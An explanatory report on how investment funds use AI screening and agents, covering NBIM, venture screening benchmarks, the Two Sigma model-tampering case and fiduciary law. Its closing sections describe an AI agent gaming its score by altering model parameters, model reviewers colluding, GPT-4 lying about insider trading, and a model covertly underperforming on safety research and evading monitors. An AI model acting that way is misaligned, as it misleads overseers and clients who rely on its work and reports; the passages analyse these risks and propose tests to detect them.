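Suppose a fund owns 7,000 companies, and 100 of them have a serious hidden problem. The fund can set its AI screen to flag companies even when the signs are weak, or only when they are strong. For simplicity, assume that analysts judge every flagged company correctly.

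| | Flags readily | Flags only strong signs |
|---|---|---|
| Troubled companies flagged | 80 | 50 |
| Sound companies flagged | 345 | 69 |
| Total for analysts to review | 425 | 119 |
| Flags that analysts reject | 81% | 58% |
| Troubled companies nobody reviews | 20 | 50 |

Analysts would probably prefer the stricter setting because it gives them far less to read and a larger share of the warnings are right. But the fund then overlooks 50 troubled companies instead of 20, and analysts can't see this on their screens or infer it from the rejection rate, even a healthy one.

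NBIM has not published how often its staff reject an AI warning. Readers can't work this out from the table of results, because it doesn't separate AI warnings from other sources, and analysts can take a warning seriously without selling. In 2025, for example, the fund opened or continued talks with 73 companies because of its risk monitoring. Other funds probably publish even less, since NBIM has come top of an international ranking of pension fund transparency three years in a row.

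NBIM finds AI screening especially useful for small companies in emerging markets, which get little coverage from data vendors and the international press. If the screen misses a problem at one of them, an analyst is unlikely to read about it elsewhere, so the fund will probably keep the shares.

To find out how well the screen works, a fund would need to record every warning, along with the model version, the evidence it found, and what the reviewer decided and why. It would also have to check companies the AI did not flag. In the example with 20 missed companies, analysts who checked 300 unflagged companies at random would have about a 40% chance of finding none of the 20. They would need to check about 900 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

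A cheaper method is to compare the AI's warnings with someone else's list of problem companies. In Norway, that list could come from the Council on Ethics, an independent body that monitors the same portfolio. The Council has its own consultant and shares relevant information with the central bank, according to the Norwegian government's *Work under the various criteria*. If the Council raised 40 companies and the AI had already flagged 30 of them, the screen would seem to catch about 75% of problems. The true figure would probably be lower, since both may rely on the same news reports. Testing the screen on old scandals would be even less reliable because of look-ahead bias.

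Reviewers also need enough experience to notice when something is missing. Larsen now gives AI the tasks his managers gave him when he joined as an analyst 12 years earlier. He worries about "destroying my own pipeline of talent", because junior staff no longer get to make the mistakes that others learned from.

### Scoring managers and questioning deals

NBIM has 111 mandates with outside managers, who invest 1,062 billion kroner, or 5% of the fund. Seven portfolio managers oversee these mandates and have connected Claude to a database of every outside manager's daily trades since 1998. Larsen can paste in one manager's portfolio and ask Claude what the others in the same market were doing at the time.

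Another AI system scores how well inside and outside managers trade, including whether they make money when betting against the crowd. According to Larsen, it suggests that managers with good timing "swing bigger" and gives the opposite advice to those who tend to lose money when they trade. People still hire and fire the managers. The advice could backfire if a manager's good timing was luck, since the manager would take larger risks without the skill to justify them.

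GIC's best-known tools are meant to test people's decisions. The fund has built a prototype "virtual investment committee member" that uses the institution's past knowledge to generate contrarian views and challenges to assumptions. About an hour after staff upload a proposed deal's documents, the system produces a summary of the main issues and questions to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sovereign Fund GIC Uses AI 'Devil's Advocate' for Dealmaking* (2025). The tools don't choose managers or place trades.

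A tool that adds questions to a discussion is less likely to hide something than one that removes companies from a list, because committee members can still ask their own questions. But the summary also leaves things out, so if the AI reduces a 400-page file to five main issues, members who read only the summary won't learn about any others.

### Relying on a few model providers

Oscar Hjelde, an engineer at NBIM, sees AI models as a commodity and thinks the fund's advantage lies in what it knows about its own business, according to King. If he is right, NBIM should be able to change providers without losing much. But around 350 employees have written their own tools with Claude, and NBIM would have to check that the important ones still worked with another model.

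A new version of a model from the same provider may flag different companies even though the fund's policy hasn't changed. Staff could catch this by running both versions on the same few hundred companies before switching and looking into the differences.

NBIM's relationship with Anthropic has caused embarrassment. In April 2026, the Norwegian newspaper Morgenbladet revealed that Anthropic was using Tangen's praise of Claude in its marketing, and the fund's communications chief admitted that the fund should have refused to allow this. The law professor Hans Petter Graver warned that the endorsement could create a conflict of interest when the fund next buys AI services, Nordseth reported. Anthropic also helps train the fund's "AI ambassadors", employees who encourage their colleagues to use AI, so they may know its products better than those of its rivals.

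NBIM has partnerships with more than one AI provider and builds much of its own software. *Strategy 28* includes plans to manage dependence on outside suppliers, recover from IT failures and set "clear guardrails" for AI. It does not set a deadline for getting essential tools running on another provider's model if the current one becomes unavailable. The central bank's governor, Bache (2026), told parliament in *Norges Bank's management of the Government Pension Fund Global* that the bank's Executive Board emphasises responsible use of AI and has focused on operational resilience.

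For now, a long-term investor can usually wait a few days for a summary during an outage. An outage would be more serious if agents were making some of the decisions, as Kirkeberg expects, and the people who used to make them had moved to other work.

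## Algorithms that find and screen deals in venture capital and private equity

When NBIM's risk screen leads it to sell a company's shares, another investor buys them and the company carries on. But if an investor's software rejects a start-up and other investors reject it too, the start-up may have to close for lack of money. A start-up that passes the screen often gains a director as well as money, because venture and buyout investors commonly want a board seat. Investors who can't get one often ask for the right to send an observer, according to the law firm Troutman's *Third Circuit Clarifies Board Observers Are Not Subject to Section 11 Liability* (2019).

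### The deal funnel

The average venture firm invests in four of every 200 companies it considers, according to a survey cited in *Machine Learning About Venture Capital Choices* (Lyonnet and Stern, 2025). *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* (Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues, 2026) describes how firms use software at each stage of investing. It is based on interviews with 30 people at firms that already use AI heavily, so other firms probably use AI less.

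1. **Sourcing and screening.** Software collects signs of progress, such as hiring, web traffic and product launches. It scores the companies and passes the best ones to a person. One firm's system cuts about 1,000 leads a week to a few dozen.
2. **Due diligence.** Staff check the company's accounts, contracts and founders. Language models make the documents searchable and draft parts of the investment memo.
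3. **Investment committee.** The partners decide, and the firm negotiates the price and terms. Some firms have AI look for weak arguments in the memo first.
4. **After the investment.** The investor monitors the company, helps it find staff and customers, and may sit on its board.

Almost every firm interviewed leaves the third stage to people, partly because clients want a person to be accountable. But at one firm, only the top 5% to 7% of founding teams get a partner's direct attention, and the software's score may be the final decision for most of the other teams.

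### What a screen misses

Suppose 10,000 companies are looking for money and 100 of them would succeed. A screen catches 60% of those and wrongly passes 5% of the rest.

| | Would succeed | Would not succeed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to investors | 60 | 495 | 555 |
| Rejected | 40 | 9,405 | 9,445 |

The screen cuts the number of companies investors read about from 10,000 to 555 and raises the share that would succeed from 1% to almost 11%. But it also removes 40 of the 100 companies that would have succeeded.

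How much this matters to founders depends on whether other investors use similar screens. If five investors had independent screens of this quality, only about one of the 100 good companies would fail all five. If they used the same data and similar models, the same 40 could fail all five. Hellmann and colleagues expect firms' AI tools to become more alike because most rely on widely available information. They also expect founders to gain bargaining power as more investors find them, though that won't help a founder whom every screen rejects.

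A venture firm also finds it hard to learn from these mistakes. If a rejected company closes because nobody funded it, the firm's records list the company as a failure, and a model trained on those records will treat the rejection as correct.

Interviewees told Hellmann and colleagues that some founders have started rewriting their websites and profiles to include the words they think the screening software looks for. Some investors see this as resourceful, while others have added checks.

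### Motherbrain, Beacon and Correlation Ventures

The Swedish private equity firm EQT started its Motherbrain platform in 2016 to help its venture arm find start-ups, according to EQT's *Motherbrain*. The early models used data such as website traffic to predict which companies were doing well. EQT Ventures' head of AI, Alexander Fred-Ojala, says in Tech.eu's *How EQT uses AI to see the startup world differently* (2025) that language models can now also read notes from old meetings. Dealmakers see a ranked list, with reasons for each ranking, and decide which companies to pursue.

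In slides from 2022, EQT credited Motherbrain with sourcing 15 investments. One was a company that Workday bought for $700 million, which returned 7.7 times the money invested. FF News puts the 15 investments at €200 million, less than 0.1% of the €269 billion that EQT (2026) now manages. One good sale is weak evidence about the other 14, and EQT's dealmakers might have found some of these companies anyway. A better test would compare returns on the companies Motherbrain found with returns on those found through personal contacts.

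SignalFire, an American venture firm, has a similar platform called Beacon, which tracks start-ups and the movement of skilled staff between companies. Its investors still choose the deals. Correlation Ventures relies more on its model, which it trained on past venture deals. The firm invests alongside other venture firms and does not take board seats, so it can decide quickly.

Hellmann and colleagues found two firms that go further. One counts its model as a member of the investment committee, along with two partners, and considers a deal only if the model recommends it. The other has no committee and invests when several of its models agree. Its own process is fully automated, but it depends on other investors' judgement. It never leads a deal, accepts only terms set in advance, and judges founders by the record of the investors who backed them earlier.

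### QuantumLight

Nik Storonsky, who runs the banking app Revolut, co-founded QuantumLight in 2022. Axios (2025) reported that QuantumLight's $250 million first fund would put investment decisions "entirely in the hands of an AI". Finextra reported more cautiously that the firm's model, Aleph, had recommended all 17 deals the firm had made so far.

Other accounts give people a larger role at QuantumLight. The firm's model uses data from 20 providers to shortlist the top 4% of companies, and experts then carry out due diligence and make the final decisions, according to Raison's *Quantum Light* (2026). QuantumLight's chief executive said Storonsky was "part of all the major decisions", according to Stupples and Bergen's *Revolut billionaire Nik Storonsky embraces AI by launching ‘truly systematic’ $200 million VC firm* (2024).

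These accounts are compatible with the claim about the 17 deals. If the model scored 10,000 companies, its shortlist would contain 400, and people would have rejected about 96% of those to choose 17, the same proportion that the model rejected.

QuantumLight closed a second fund of $500 million in August 2026. The Next Web's *Revolut’s Nik Storonsky closes a $500m fund for his algorithm-run venture firm* (2026) points out that the first fund is far too young to show whether the model beats the market. Raison, which sells access to QuantumLight's funds, says Aleph consistently outperforms the top 10% of venture funds, but this claim is based partly on back-tests.

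### The algorithm that joined a board

In May 2014 the Hong Kong firm Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board, in the press release *Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member*. The program looked for financing trends in databases of life science companies. Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board* reported that VITAL "gets to vote" on investments like the other members.

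VITAL could not legally be a director or cast a director's vote, because a director of a Hong Kong company has to be a person or, in some cases, another company. The story still circulates, wrongly, as the first case of a machine with a board vote. The human directors could choose to treat VITAL's recommendation as a vote, or refuse to invest without it, but the decision was legally theirs. According to Business Insider, the firm described independent decision-making as a goal. Gizmodo's *Venture Capital Firm Appoints Machine Intelligence As Board Member* suggested at the time that the appointment was a bid for media attention.

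### Can a model predict which start-ups succeed?

Lyonnet and Stern used French tax records and a large official survey of new businesses to follow companies that venture capital investors turned down, which isn't possible in most studies of venture capital. Their sample covers 121,936 companies founded between 1998 and 2010.

Researchers trained a model to predict a company's revenue after five years from facts an investor could easily learn at the start, such as the founder's education and the industry. They tested it on 37,353 companies founded in 2010, of which 120 had venture backing.

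| Group in the test | Average log revenue after five years |
|---|---|
| All companies | 2.43 |
| Venture-backed companies | 2.82 |
| The model's top picks | 6.05 |

Failed companies count as zero. Investors did better than average, but they backed some companies whose poor results the model could predict and missed others whose success it could predict. They also gave too much weight to some signs of success. Graduates of elite schools were three times as likely to get funding as their predicted chances of a sale or stock market listing justified, founders in Paris were twice as likely, and men were 1.4 times as likely.

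Lyonnet and Stern estimate that dropping the half of venture-backed companies with the worst predictions would have raised the average return multiple (money returned divided by money invested) by 40%. Investing only in the top 1% of all companies by predicted revenue would have raised it by almost 200%. The estimated gain was 50% when picks were limited to the industries and places where investors were already active.

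These returns are estimates based on revenue, because nobody can observe what an investor would have earned on a company they didn't back. Revenue after five years can be a poor guide to what venture investors look for, since a company developing a drug may have none by then. The data also don't show which founders wanted venture capital.

When Lyonnet and Stern trained the model to predict sales and listings instead, it found only as many companies that were sold or listed as the investors had. That comparison favours the investors, who help their companies reach a sale, but it still makes the 200% figure look optimistic. The evidence that investors could avoid some bad companies is stronger, because the model's rankings were also useful among companies that had received venture money.

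### Why better screening can miss the biggest winners

In *Data-driven Investors*, Bonelli (2023) studied venture firms that had adopted tools such as machine learning. These firms got better at judging start-ups that resembled earlier ones and invested more in such start-ups. They also became less likely to fund the innovative start-ups that achieve rare, major success. According to HEC Paris, the companies they chose were more likely to survive and raise more money, but fewer of them later listed on the stock market or produced many patents.

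A screening model that makes fewer mistakes can still lower a fund's returns if it rejects some of the rare huge winners. In an invented example, a fund makes 20 equal investments. On average, 12 fail, 7 return twice the money and 1 returns 50 times the money, so the fund makes 3.2 times what it invested. A screen then cuts the failures to 8 but also lowers the average number of huge winners to 0.8. If the rest still return twice the money, the fund makes about 3.1 times what it invested. Real venture returns also depend heavily on a few companies.

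ECGI, a corporate governance research network, discusses the possibility that data tools could also help unusual founders by finding companies with no personal connection to the investor. But a firm that finds more unusual companies may still reject them if it scores them by their resemblance to past winners.

### Tests of language models

Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025), in *VCBench*, asked nine language models to pick successful founders from 9,000 anonymous career histories. A founder counted as successful if their company had been sold or listed for more than $500 million, or had raised more than that. 810 founders (9%) met this standard. In the table, precision is the share of a model's picks who succeeded. The last two columns are calculated from the published averages.

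| Model | Precision | Founders picked | Successful founders found, of 810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | about 41 | about 24 |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | about 65 | about 35 |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | about 450 | about 131 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | about 4,440 | about 560 |

A fund that makes 20 investments might like DeepSeek-V3's short list, but as a first screen it would reject 97% of the successful founders.

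In reality, only about 1.9% of comparable start-ups succeed, compared with 5.6% of those that leading venture firms back. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not hold at the 1.9% rate. If GPT-4o still found the same share of successes and raised false alarms as often, its precision would be about 7.4%, still better than the leading firms. A bigger problem with the comparison is that venture firms can invest only in companies that they hear about and that accept their money.

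Look-ahead bias is a risk here too. When founders' profiles were less anonymous, GPT-4o's precision rose from 29% to 46%, and Chen and colleagues suspect this was mainly because it recognised some of the founders. After full anonymisation, a model without web access could name only 1.3% of a sample of successful founders.

Later work on the same data suggests that much of the available information is quite simple. *When Career Data Runs Out* (2026) reached a precision of 32.8% on a private test with conventional machine learning. In validation, its model scored 0.303 on a combined measure of precision and recall (the share of successes found), while rules based only on a founder's earlier exits scored 0.289. Adding features from a language model made no clear difference. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) had GPT-5.2 write screening rules that people can read and reached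 a precision of 37.5%, though this was in cross-validation on the public profiles. A rule that favours people who have already sold a company may well predict success, but it would do little for first-time founders.

Models do worse when they are given less information about the company. *PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) used 67,292 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people vote on new products. Only 0.78% led to a Series A, usually a start-up's first large funding round, within 18 months. Three Gemini models ranked the launches less accurately than a simple regression, and the most capable of the three did worst, but they were given only anonymous numbers and no description of the product. Luck inflated the winning model's score, as it does with trading strategies. The best of 144 experiments scored 0.284 on the data used to choose it and 0.097 on new data.

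In *DIALECTIC*, Bae, Malberg and colleagues (2026) built a system in which language-model agents argue for and against each investment. They tested it on 259 start-ups from five venture funds' watchlists and report that it matched the investors' precision. However, the investors had backed only six of these companies, two of which succeeded, so their true success rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 78%. On the final test, the system's ranking scored 0.242 on a measure where a random ranking would score about 0.25. These results are not evidence that the system can pick successful start-ups, though the debate may produce useful arguments for a human reader.

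The most encouraging result comes from *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026). Models and people ranked 30 technology projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter while the projects were still raising money, so nobody could know the outcome. The best model's ranking had a correlation of 0.74 with the results, compared with 0.04 to 0.45 for 346 managers and three trained investors. Teams of people and AI did no better than the best model alone, which counts against the idea that adding a person always helps. But the test measured how much money a project raised from the public, which is very different from a company's value ten years later.

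### AI agents in due diligence

A buyout firm may study a single company for months before buying it, so it needs less help with screening and more with documents. Most public information about how buyout firms use agents comes from companies that sell or use them. Fortune (2025) reported that Model ML, a start-up that sells such software, says it can collect a firm's data and write a 100-page memo. Its chief executive promises that "you never have to go and gather information".

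Fred-Ojala told Tech.eu that staff at EQT's venture arm can also have an agent analyse all the public data on a company and compare it with EQT's own records, and that computing power is the main limit on doing this more widely. EQT plans to use Motherbrain to find companies for the Scaleup Europe Fund, whose investment committee will have a human chair (EQT, 2026).

These accounts describe what the tools do, but not how often the tools are wrong. Hellmann and colleagues' interviews are more independent, but they cover venture firms and don't measure errors either. Published measurements of these errors at buyout firms are hard to find.

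A firm could test an AI agent on its old deals by giving it only the documents that were available before each purchase. The firm could then count how many of the later problems the agent identified and compare the result with what the original team found. To limit look-ahead bias, the firm would have to remove anything written after the purchase and choose companies whose later troubles never made the news.

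Even a very accurate tool can miss something important. Suppose a company has 50 contracts that let a customer leave if the company changes hands, and an agent has a 98% chance of finding each one. If its errors are independent, it has a 64% chance of missing at least one. If a missed contract is with the largest customer, the buyer may have paid far too much, and can't resell the company as quickly as a hedge fund could sell a share.

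## The altered models at Two Sigma

A hedge fund can usually sell a bad share within hours, but only if somebody notices the problem. Two Sigma, a New York quant firm that manages about $70 billion, took 21 months to discover that an employee had been changing the models behind some of its trades. The models had passed review, and some funds made more money because of the changes. A January 2025 SEC order describes how this happened.

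### Protected code and open parameters

Two Sigma's researchers, called modelers, build models that forecast the returns of shares and other assets. A new model reaches the market in roughly four steps:

1. A modeler writes the model and tests it on past data.
2. The firm reviews the model and approves it for use. It wants forecasts that it doesn't already have, so a model that repeats an existing one is worth little.
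3. The portfolio management and trading group decides whether to use the model and how much weight to give it. This is how Jian Wu, a modeler whom prosecutors later charged with fraud, described the process, according to Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Researcher Fights Hedge Fund Over Blame for US$170 Mil Loss*.
4. Trading systems turn the combined forecasts into positions.

A model consists of code and parameters, the numbers that the code uses. According to the SEC's order, Two Sigma kept its models' code in a protected file. But it stored large parameters in a database called celFS, which many employees could change.

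Suppose the code forecasts a stock's return by multiplying the company's cheapness score by a number stored in celFS. If someone changes that number from 0.3 to 0.6, the forecast doubles without any change to the code. A reviewer who compared the live code with the approved version would find no difference.

### How a model avoids repeating another one's bets

Two models can find the same pattern using different measures. One might favour companies whose share prices are low relative to their profits, and another those whose prices are low relative to their sales. Many of the same companies will score well on both. If the firm adds the two forecasts, it counts much of the same evidence twice and buys too many of their shares.

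A decorrelation parameter prevents this by removing some or all of the overlap from the new model's forecast. A simple version, which is not Two Sigma's own formula, is

total = old + new − d × overlap

Here d is the decorrelation parameter. Suppose an existing model gives a share a signal of 1.0 and a new model gives it 0.9, of which 0.8 repeats the existing model's signal. The last column below shows the position size from the textbook formula, using the total as the forecast in per cent, volatility of 20% and risk aversion of 4.

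| Decorrelation parameter | New model adds | Total signal | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (full correction) | 0.1 | 1.1 | 6.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 9.4% |
| 0 (no correction) | 0.9 | 1.9 | 11.9% |

Setting the parameter to zero makes the new model seem to contribute nine times as much as it does. A modeler whose bonus depends on that contribution would look far more valuable.

The fund's position ends up 73% larger than it should be. Its expected profit also rises by 73%, but the variance of its returns roughly triples. In the textbook model, the client loses about half the risk-adjusted benefit of owning the share. The fund may still make money, which makes the mistake harder to see.

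### From the first warning to the discovery

The SEC (2025) found that employees had recognised the weakness by March 2019, but Two Sigma waited until August 2023 to address it. During that time it had no written policy for dealing with the problem.

The deliberate changes began in November 2021 and eventually affected 14 models. In May 2022, someone accidentally overwrote parameters in the database, which showed that parameters could be wrongly changed even when nobody meant any harm. A full comparison of the stored parameters with the approved ones at that point could have exposed the deliberate changes, which continued for another 15 months.

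The firm also had a ticket system through which staff could request changes, but it carried out the requests without reviewing them. Such a system at least records who asked for what, but human review would require someone with the information and authority to refuse a request to look at it first.

Two Sigma discovered the changes in August 2023 and told its clients in October. It said in letters that the changes had produced $450 million in gains for some funds and $170 million in losses for others. The SEC's figures are slightly lower, at more than $400 million in gains and about $165 million in losses.

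The firm's total profit therefore improved by more than $200 million, but that total doesn't show the losses of clients in some funds, who get nothing from another fund's gains. According to a Wall Street Journal report that Bloomberg cites, Two Sigma's employees had invested in the funds that gained.

Two Sigma repaid the $165 million during the SEC's investigation and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC treated the firm's failure for years to fix a known weakness as a breach of its fiduciary duty.

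The settlement also covered Two Sigma's separation agreements, which required departing employees to state that they had not complained to any government agency. Someone who had reported the weak controls to the SEC would have had to lie, or reveal the complaint and perhaps lose their severance pay.

### The charges against Jian Wu

The SEC and federal prosecutors brought fraud cases against Wu in September 2025. No court has ruled on their allegations.

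According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu told Two Sigma that his models produced unique forecasts, but his secret changes made them largely replicate other models' forecasts. As a result, the firm allegedly traded in different amounts and at different times than it had intended.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud* that Wu altered the models for money and tested them on data that gave a false picture of how they would perform. When the firm uncovered the scheme, he allegedly changed the parameters again to hide what he had done.

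Wu has said he earned $4.2 million in 2020, $2.8 million in 2021 and about $23 million in 2022. Prosecutors say his 2022 pay was inflated and that he spent some of it on a Manhattan apartment, which they want him to forfeit, according to West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025).

Wu denied responsibility in December 2023, long before the charges. He asked a New York court to make Two Sigma name the people who had spoken to investors and journalists about him, so that he could sue for defamation. Two Sigma called his defamation claim frivolous, and the case ended in 2024.

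In that filing, Wu blamed the losses on "abysmally weak controls" and on the people who decided how to use his models. He said researchers regularly changed live models to fix technical problems or update data, and that no formal policy required them to get approval.

The SEC found that Two Sigma lacked adequate policies, which supports part of this. Weak controls could make it harder to show that a particular change broke a rule. But they wouldn't excuse misleading tests or false statements about what a model did, if prosecutors can prove those allegations.

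Wu also blamed the lack of a policy on a feud between Two Sigma's founders, John Overdeck and David Siegel. The firm disclosed in March 2023 that its management committee had been unable to agree on several topics. It is unclear whether the feud delayed the repair of celFS, and restricting access to a database seems unlikely to have required both founders' agreement. The dispute continued after the repair, and Scott Hoffman, the co-chief executive, resigned in 2026 over "ongoing governance challenges", according to Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Co-CEO Scott Hoffman Quits as Infighting Drags On* (2026).

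Prosecutors described Wu as a fugitive when they announced the charges, each of which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025) reported that a lawyer who previously represented him did not immediately respond to its questions. No arrest or trial has become public since.

### What would have caught the changes sooner

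Returns are a poor way to detect this kind of tampering. If the entire $165 million loss had fallen on one $5 billion fund with 8% volatility, the changes would have cost the fund 3.3% over 21 months. Luck alone typically moves such a fund's return by more than 10 percentage points over that period, so the manager would have had no particular reason to suspect the models.

The forecasts themselves are much more informative. Suppose a new model's forecasts have a correlation of 0.1 with an older model's when the firm approves the new model, and the correlation jumps to 0.8 after someone removes the correction. The models might cover 3,000 shares, but companies resemble each other, so assume these provide only as much information as 100 independent ones. The typical error in one day's correlation is then about 0.1, so a jump of 0.7 would be obvious the next morning.

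An insider could make the change gradually. Spread over 21 months, the same increase comes to less than 0.002 per trading day, which nobody would spot by comparing today's forecasts with yesterday's. To catch it, the firm would have to keep the approved version, run it every day alongside the live one, and compare their forecasts.

A simpler check is to compute a fingerprint of each parameter file when the file is approved. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters even one digit of the file. A program can recompute it every night and raise an alarm if it has changed, without working out what the edit does.

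The fingerprint works well if changes are rare. If Wu was right that researchers changed live models all the time, the alarm would go off constantly. If 1,000 models each had two routine changes a month, there would be 42,000 alarms over 21 months, of which perhaps 14 would matter. At ten minutes each, checking them all would take 7,000 hours. The firm could use the fingerprint to detect every change and the comparison of forecasts to show which ones a person should check.

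### An AI system with the same access

A firm might want to give an AI agent routine work on live models, such as updating data and fixing technical faults. The agent would need permission to change parameters, and with that it could change what a fund buys without having permission to trade.

Requiring a person to approve every order might not help much. In the example above, the approver would see an order for 11.9% of the portfolio instead of 6.9%, with an approved model's forecast to justify it. The order would look normal unless the approver knew what the forecast should have been.

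The Two Sigma case suggests that a firm should control changes to its models as strictly as it controls trades. Somebody other than the author of a change should approve it and choose the data for testing it. The author shouldn't be able to edit the log of changes, given the allegation that Wu tried to hide what he had done. These controls would also help with honest mistakes, such as the overwrite of May 2022, because they apply whatever the reason for a change.

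The comparison with an AI system is weaker on motive. Wu allegedly wanted a bigger bonus, and an AI agent isn't paid one. But its developers may train or select it by a score, and if that score is the measured contribution of its models, setting the decorrelation parameter to zero would raise the score from 0.1 to 0.9. The agent could learn to do this by trial and error, without planning to deceive anyone. It might even record the change openly, so the firm would find it if someone read the log.

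An agent that did want to hide its changes would be harder to deter than an employee, because it can't go to prison. If the firm uses another copy of the same model as the reviewer, that copy might also help the agent, intentionally or not. Suppose each reviewer catches 70% of harmful changes. Two people working independently would together miss 9%, but two copies of a model with the same blind spots could miss 30%.

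In other ways, an AI agent is easier to supervise. A firm can record every command the agent gives. It can also restore the database to an earlier state and run the agent again with different instructions, whereas Two Sigma could not test what Wu would have done in 2021 under a different bonus scheme. A firm can even use a copy of the database to test whether the agent tampers with parameters when that would improve its score.

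### Evidence that AI systems hide their conduct

The Two Sigma case shows that an employee could change 14 models unnoticed, but not how likely an AI system is to try the same. The evidence on that comes from tests and from AI companies' own use of their models.

In an early example, *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 manage a simulated portfolio for a company that badly needed better results. The model received an inside tip about a merger. It often traded on the tip, even though it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, and then gave its manager a different reason for the trade. Nobody had instructed it to lie, but the researchers had designed the situation to tempt it. GPT-4 is also now so old that the result is mainly of historical interest.

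More recent evidence comes from OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). OpenAI found that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, and that its monitors mostly missed this. The underperformance seemed linked to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. OpenAI thought that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right.

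Neither example shows an AI system secretly altering a real fund's models. OpenAI's finding is specific to certain kinds of research, and a model would have no obvious reason for ethical doubts about checking parameters for a hedge fund. But the finding does show that a recent model can hide poor work without being paid to. OpenAI's staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles.

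Deliberately poor work by an agent would be harder to catch than what Wu allegedly did. If a firm asked an agent to search for altered parameters, the agent could make little effort and report that it found none. It would have changed nothing, so the fingerprints would all match and the log would contain no forbidden command.

The firm could test for this by planting 50 altered parameters in a copy of the database and asking the agent to find them. It would need to repeat the test with different descriptions of the job, because a single test with a neutral description would not show whether the description affected the result. If the agent found 45 when told that the fund invested for a children's hospital, but only 30 when told that it invested for a weapons manufacturer, the difference would be too large to attribute to chance.

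## Who answers in law when an algorithm invests badly

Nobody can fine or sue an AI agent, so a client who loses money because of one has to claim against a person or a company. In the Two Sigma case, the SEC held the firm responsible for its weak controls, even though an employee had allegedly made the changes. American law treats software in much the same way, because whoever agreed to manage the money owes the duty to the client. The law is much less clear about what a careful manager has to do and how a client could prove that a manager had failed to do it.

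### Care and loyalty

Investment advisers, including most American fund managers, are fiduciaries under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides their duty into care and loyalty. The duty of care requires an adviser to understand what the client wants, give advice in the client's best interest, and keep monitoring for as long as the relationship requires. The adviser must also investigate investments well enough to avoid relying on materially wrong or incomplete information. The duty of loyalty forbids an adviser to put its own interests ahead of the client's. It must remove conflicts of interest, such as Schwab's profit from its robo-adviser clients' cash, or disclose them fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

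The interpretation expressly covers robo-advisers. An adviser and a client can agree on a narrow job, but the client can't waive the fiduciary duty altogether. So a contract could allow a model to choose every share without anyone reviewing its orders, but the adviser would still be a fiduciary.

The SEC can bring some cases under the Investment Advisers Act by proving only negligence, without showing that anyone meant to harm the client. The Supreme Court ruled in 1979, in *Transamerica v. Lewis*, that clients can use the Act to cancel an advisory contract and recover fees, but not to sue for damages. To recover investment losses, they need another legal basis, such as the contract, state law or pension law.

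### Prudence in pension funds

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) covers most pension plans run by private employers in the United States. Those in charge of these plans must act solely in the members' interest, with the care and skill of a prudent person who knows the field. If they don't, they are personally liable for the resulting losses, and members can sue them. Public-school teachers' funds are usually exempt because ERISA doesn't cover government plans, but state laws tend to impose similar duties.

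Courts judge prudence mainly by how trustees reached their decision. If a fund loses 20%, trustees who compared three managers, asked how each one tested its models and wrote down their reasons still have a good defence, while those who chose a model after one sales presentation have a weak one.

ERISA also lets trustees appoint an outside manager and avoid liability for its individual decisions, as long as they choose and monitor it prudently. But the manager must be a registered adviser, a bank or an insurer, and must accept in writing that it is a fiduciary. Software can't meet these conditions, so trustees who subscribe to a language model and buy what it suggests keep all the responsibility for picking shares, much of which they could have passed on by hiring a quant firm.

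### AXA Rosenberg's coding error

AXA Rosenberg, a quant firm owned by the French insurer AXA, used a model developed by its co-founder, Barr Rosenberg. Some parts of the program gave figures as decimals and others as percentages. Nobody had made sure that the program converted them, so the optimiser gave some risks far too little weight. (A risk of 5% that enters the calculation as 0.05 looks a hundred times smaller than it is.)

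Rosenberg learned of the error in June 2009 but told colleagues to keep quiet about it and not to fix it immediately, according to the SEC (2011). Finextra's *Axa Rosenberg pays $242m over quant coding cock-up and cover-up* reported that the chief executive found out in November. In 2011 the firm agreed to repay clients $217 million and pay a $25 million penalty, without admitting or denying the findings. Penalties totaled $27.5 million, and the cases were the first enforcement actions over errors in a quantitative investment model, according to the SEC's *AXA Rosenberg*.

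The cover-up made this an easier case than most. If the firm had told its clients in June 2009 and fixed the error the same week, the clients would still have lost money while the error went unnoticed, but the SEC would have had to show that a careful firm would have found it sooner.

### False claims about using AI

Regulators have also found it fairly easy to punish firms that lie about having AI, known as AI washing. In March 2024 the SEC (2024) announced settlements with two advisers. The SEC found that Delphia had claimed for years to use machine learning on its clients' data to choose investments, but it couldn't do this. It also found that Global Predictions had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and that its contract limited its liability in a way the rules didn't allow. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, and neither admitted or denied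 the findings.

Later cases have included charges against individuals. In a settled case over false claims about automated AI trading, the SEC charged an adviser, its parent company, the parent's chief executive and a board member, according to the law firm Seward & Kissel (2024). A self-styled hedge fund chief who had pleaded guilty to a similar fraud finalised a $4.1 million settlement with the SEC in December 2025 (Ruscoe, 2025, *Bogus AI Hedge Fund Chief Finalizes $4.1M SEC Deal*).

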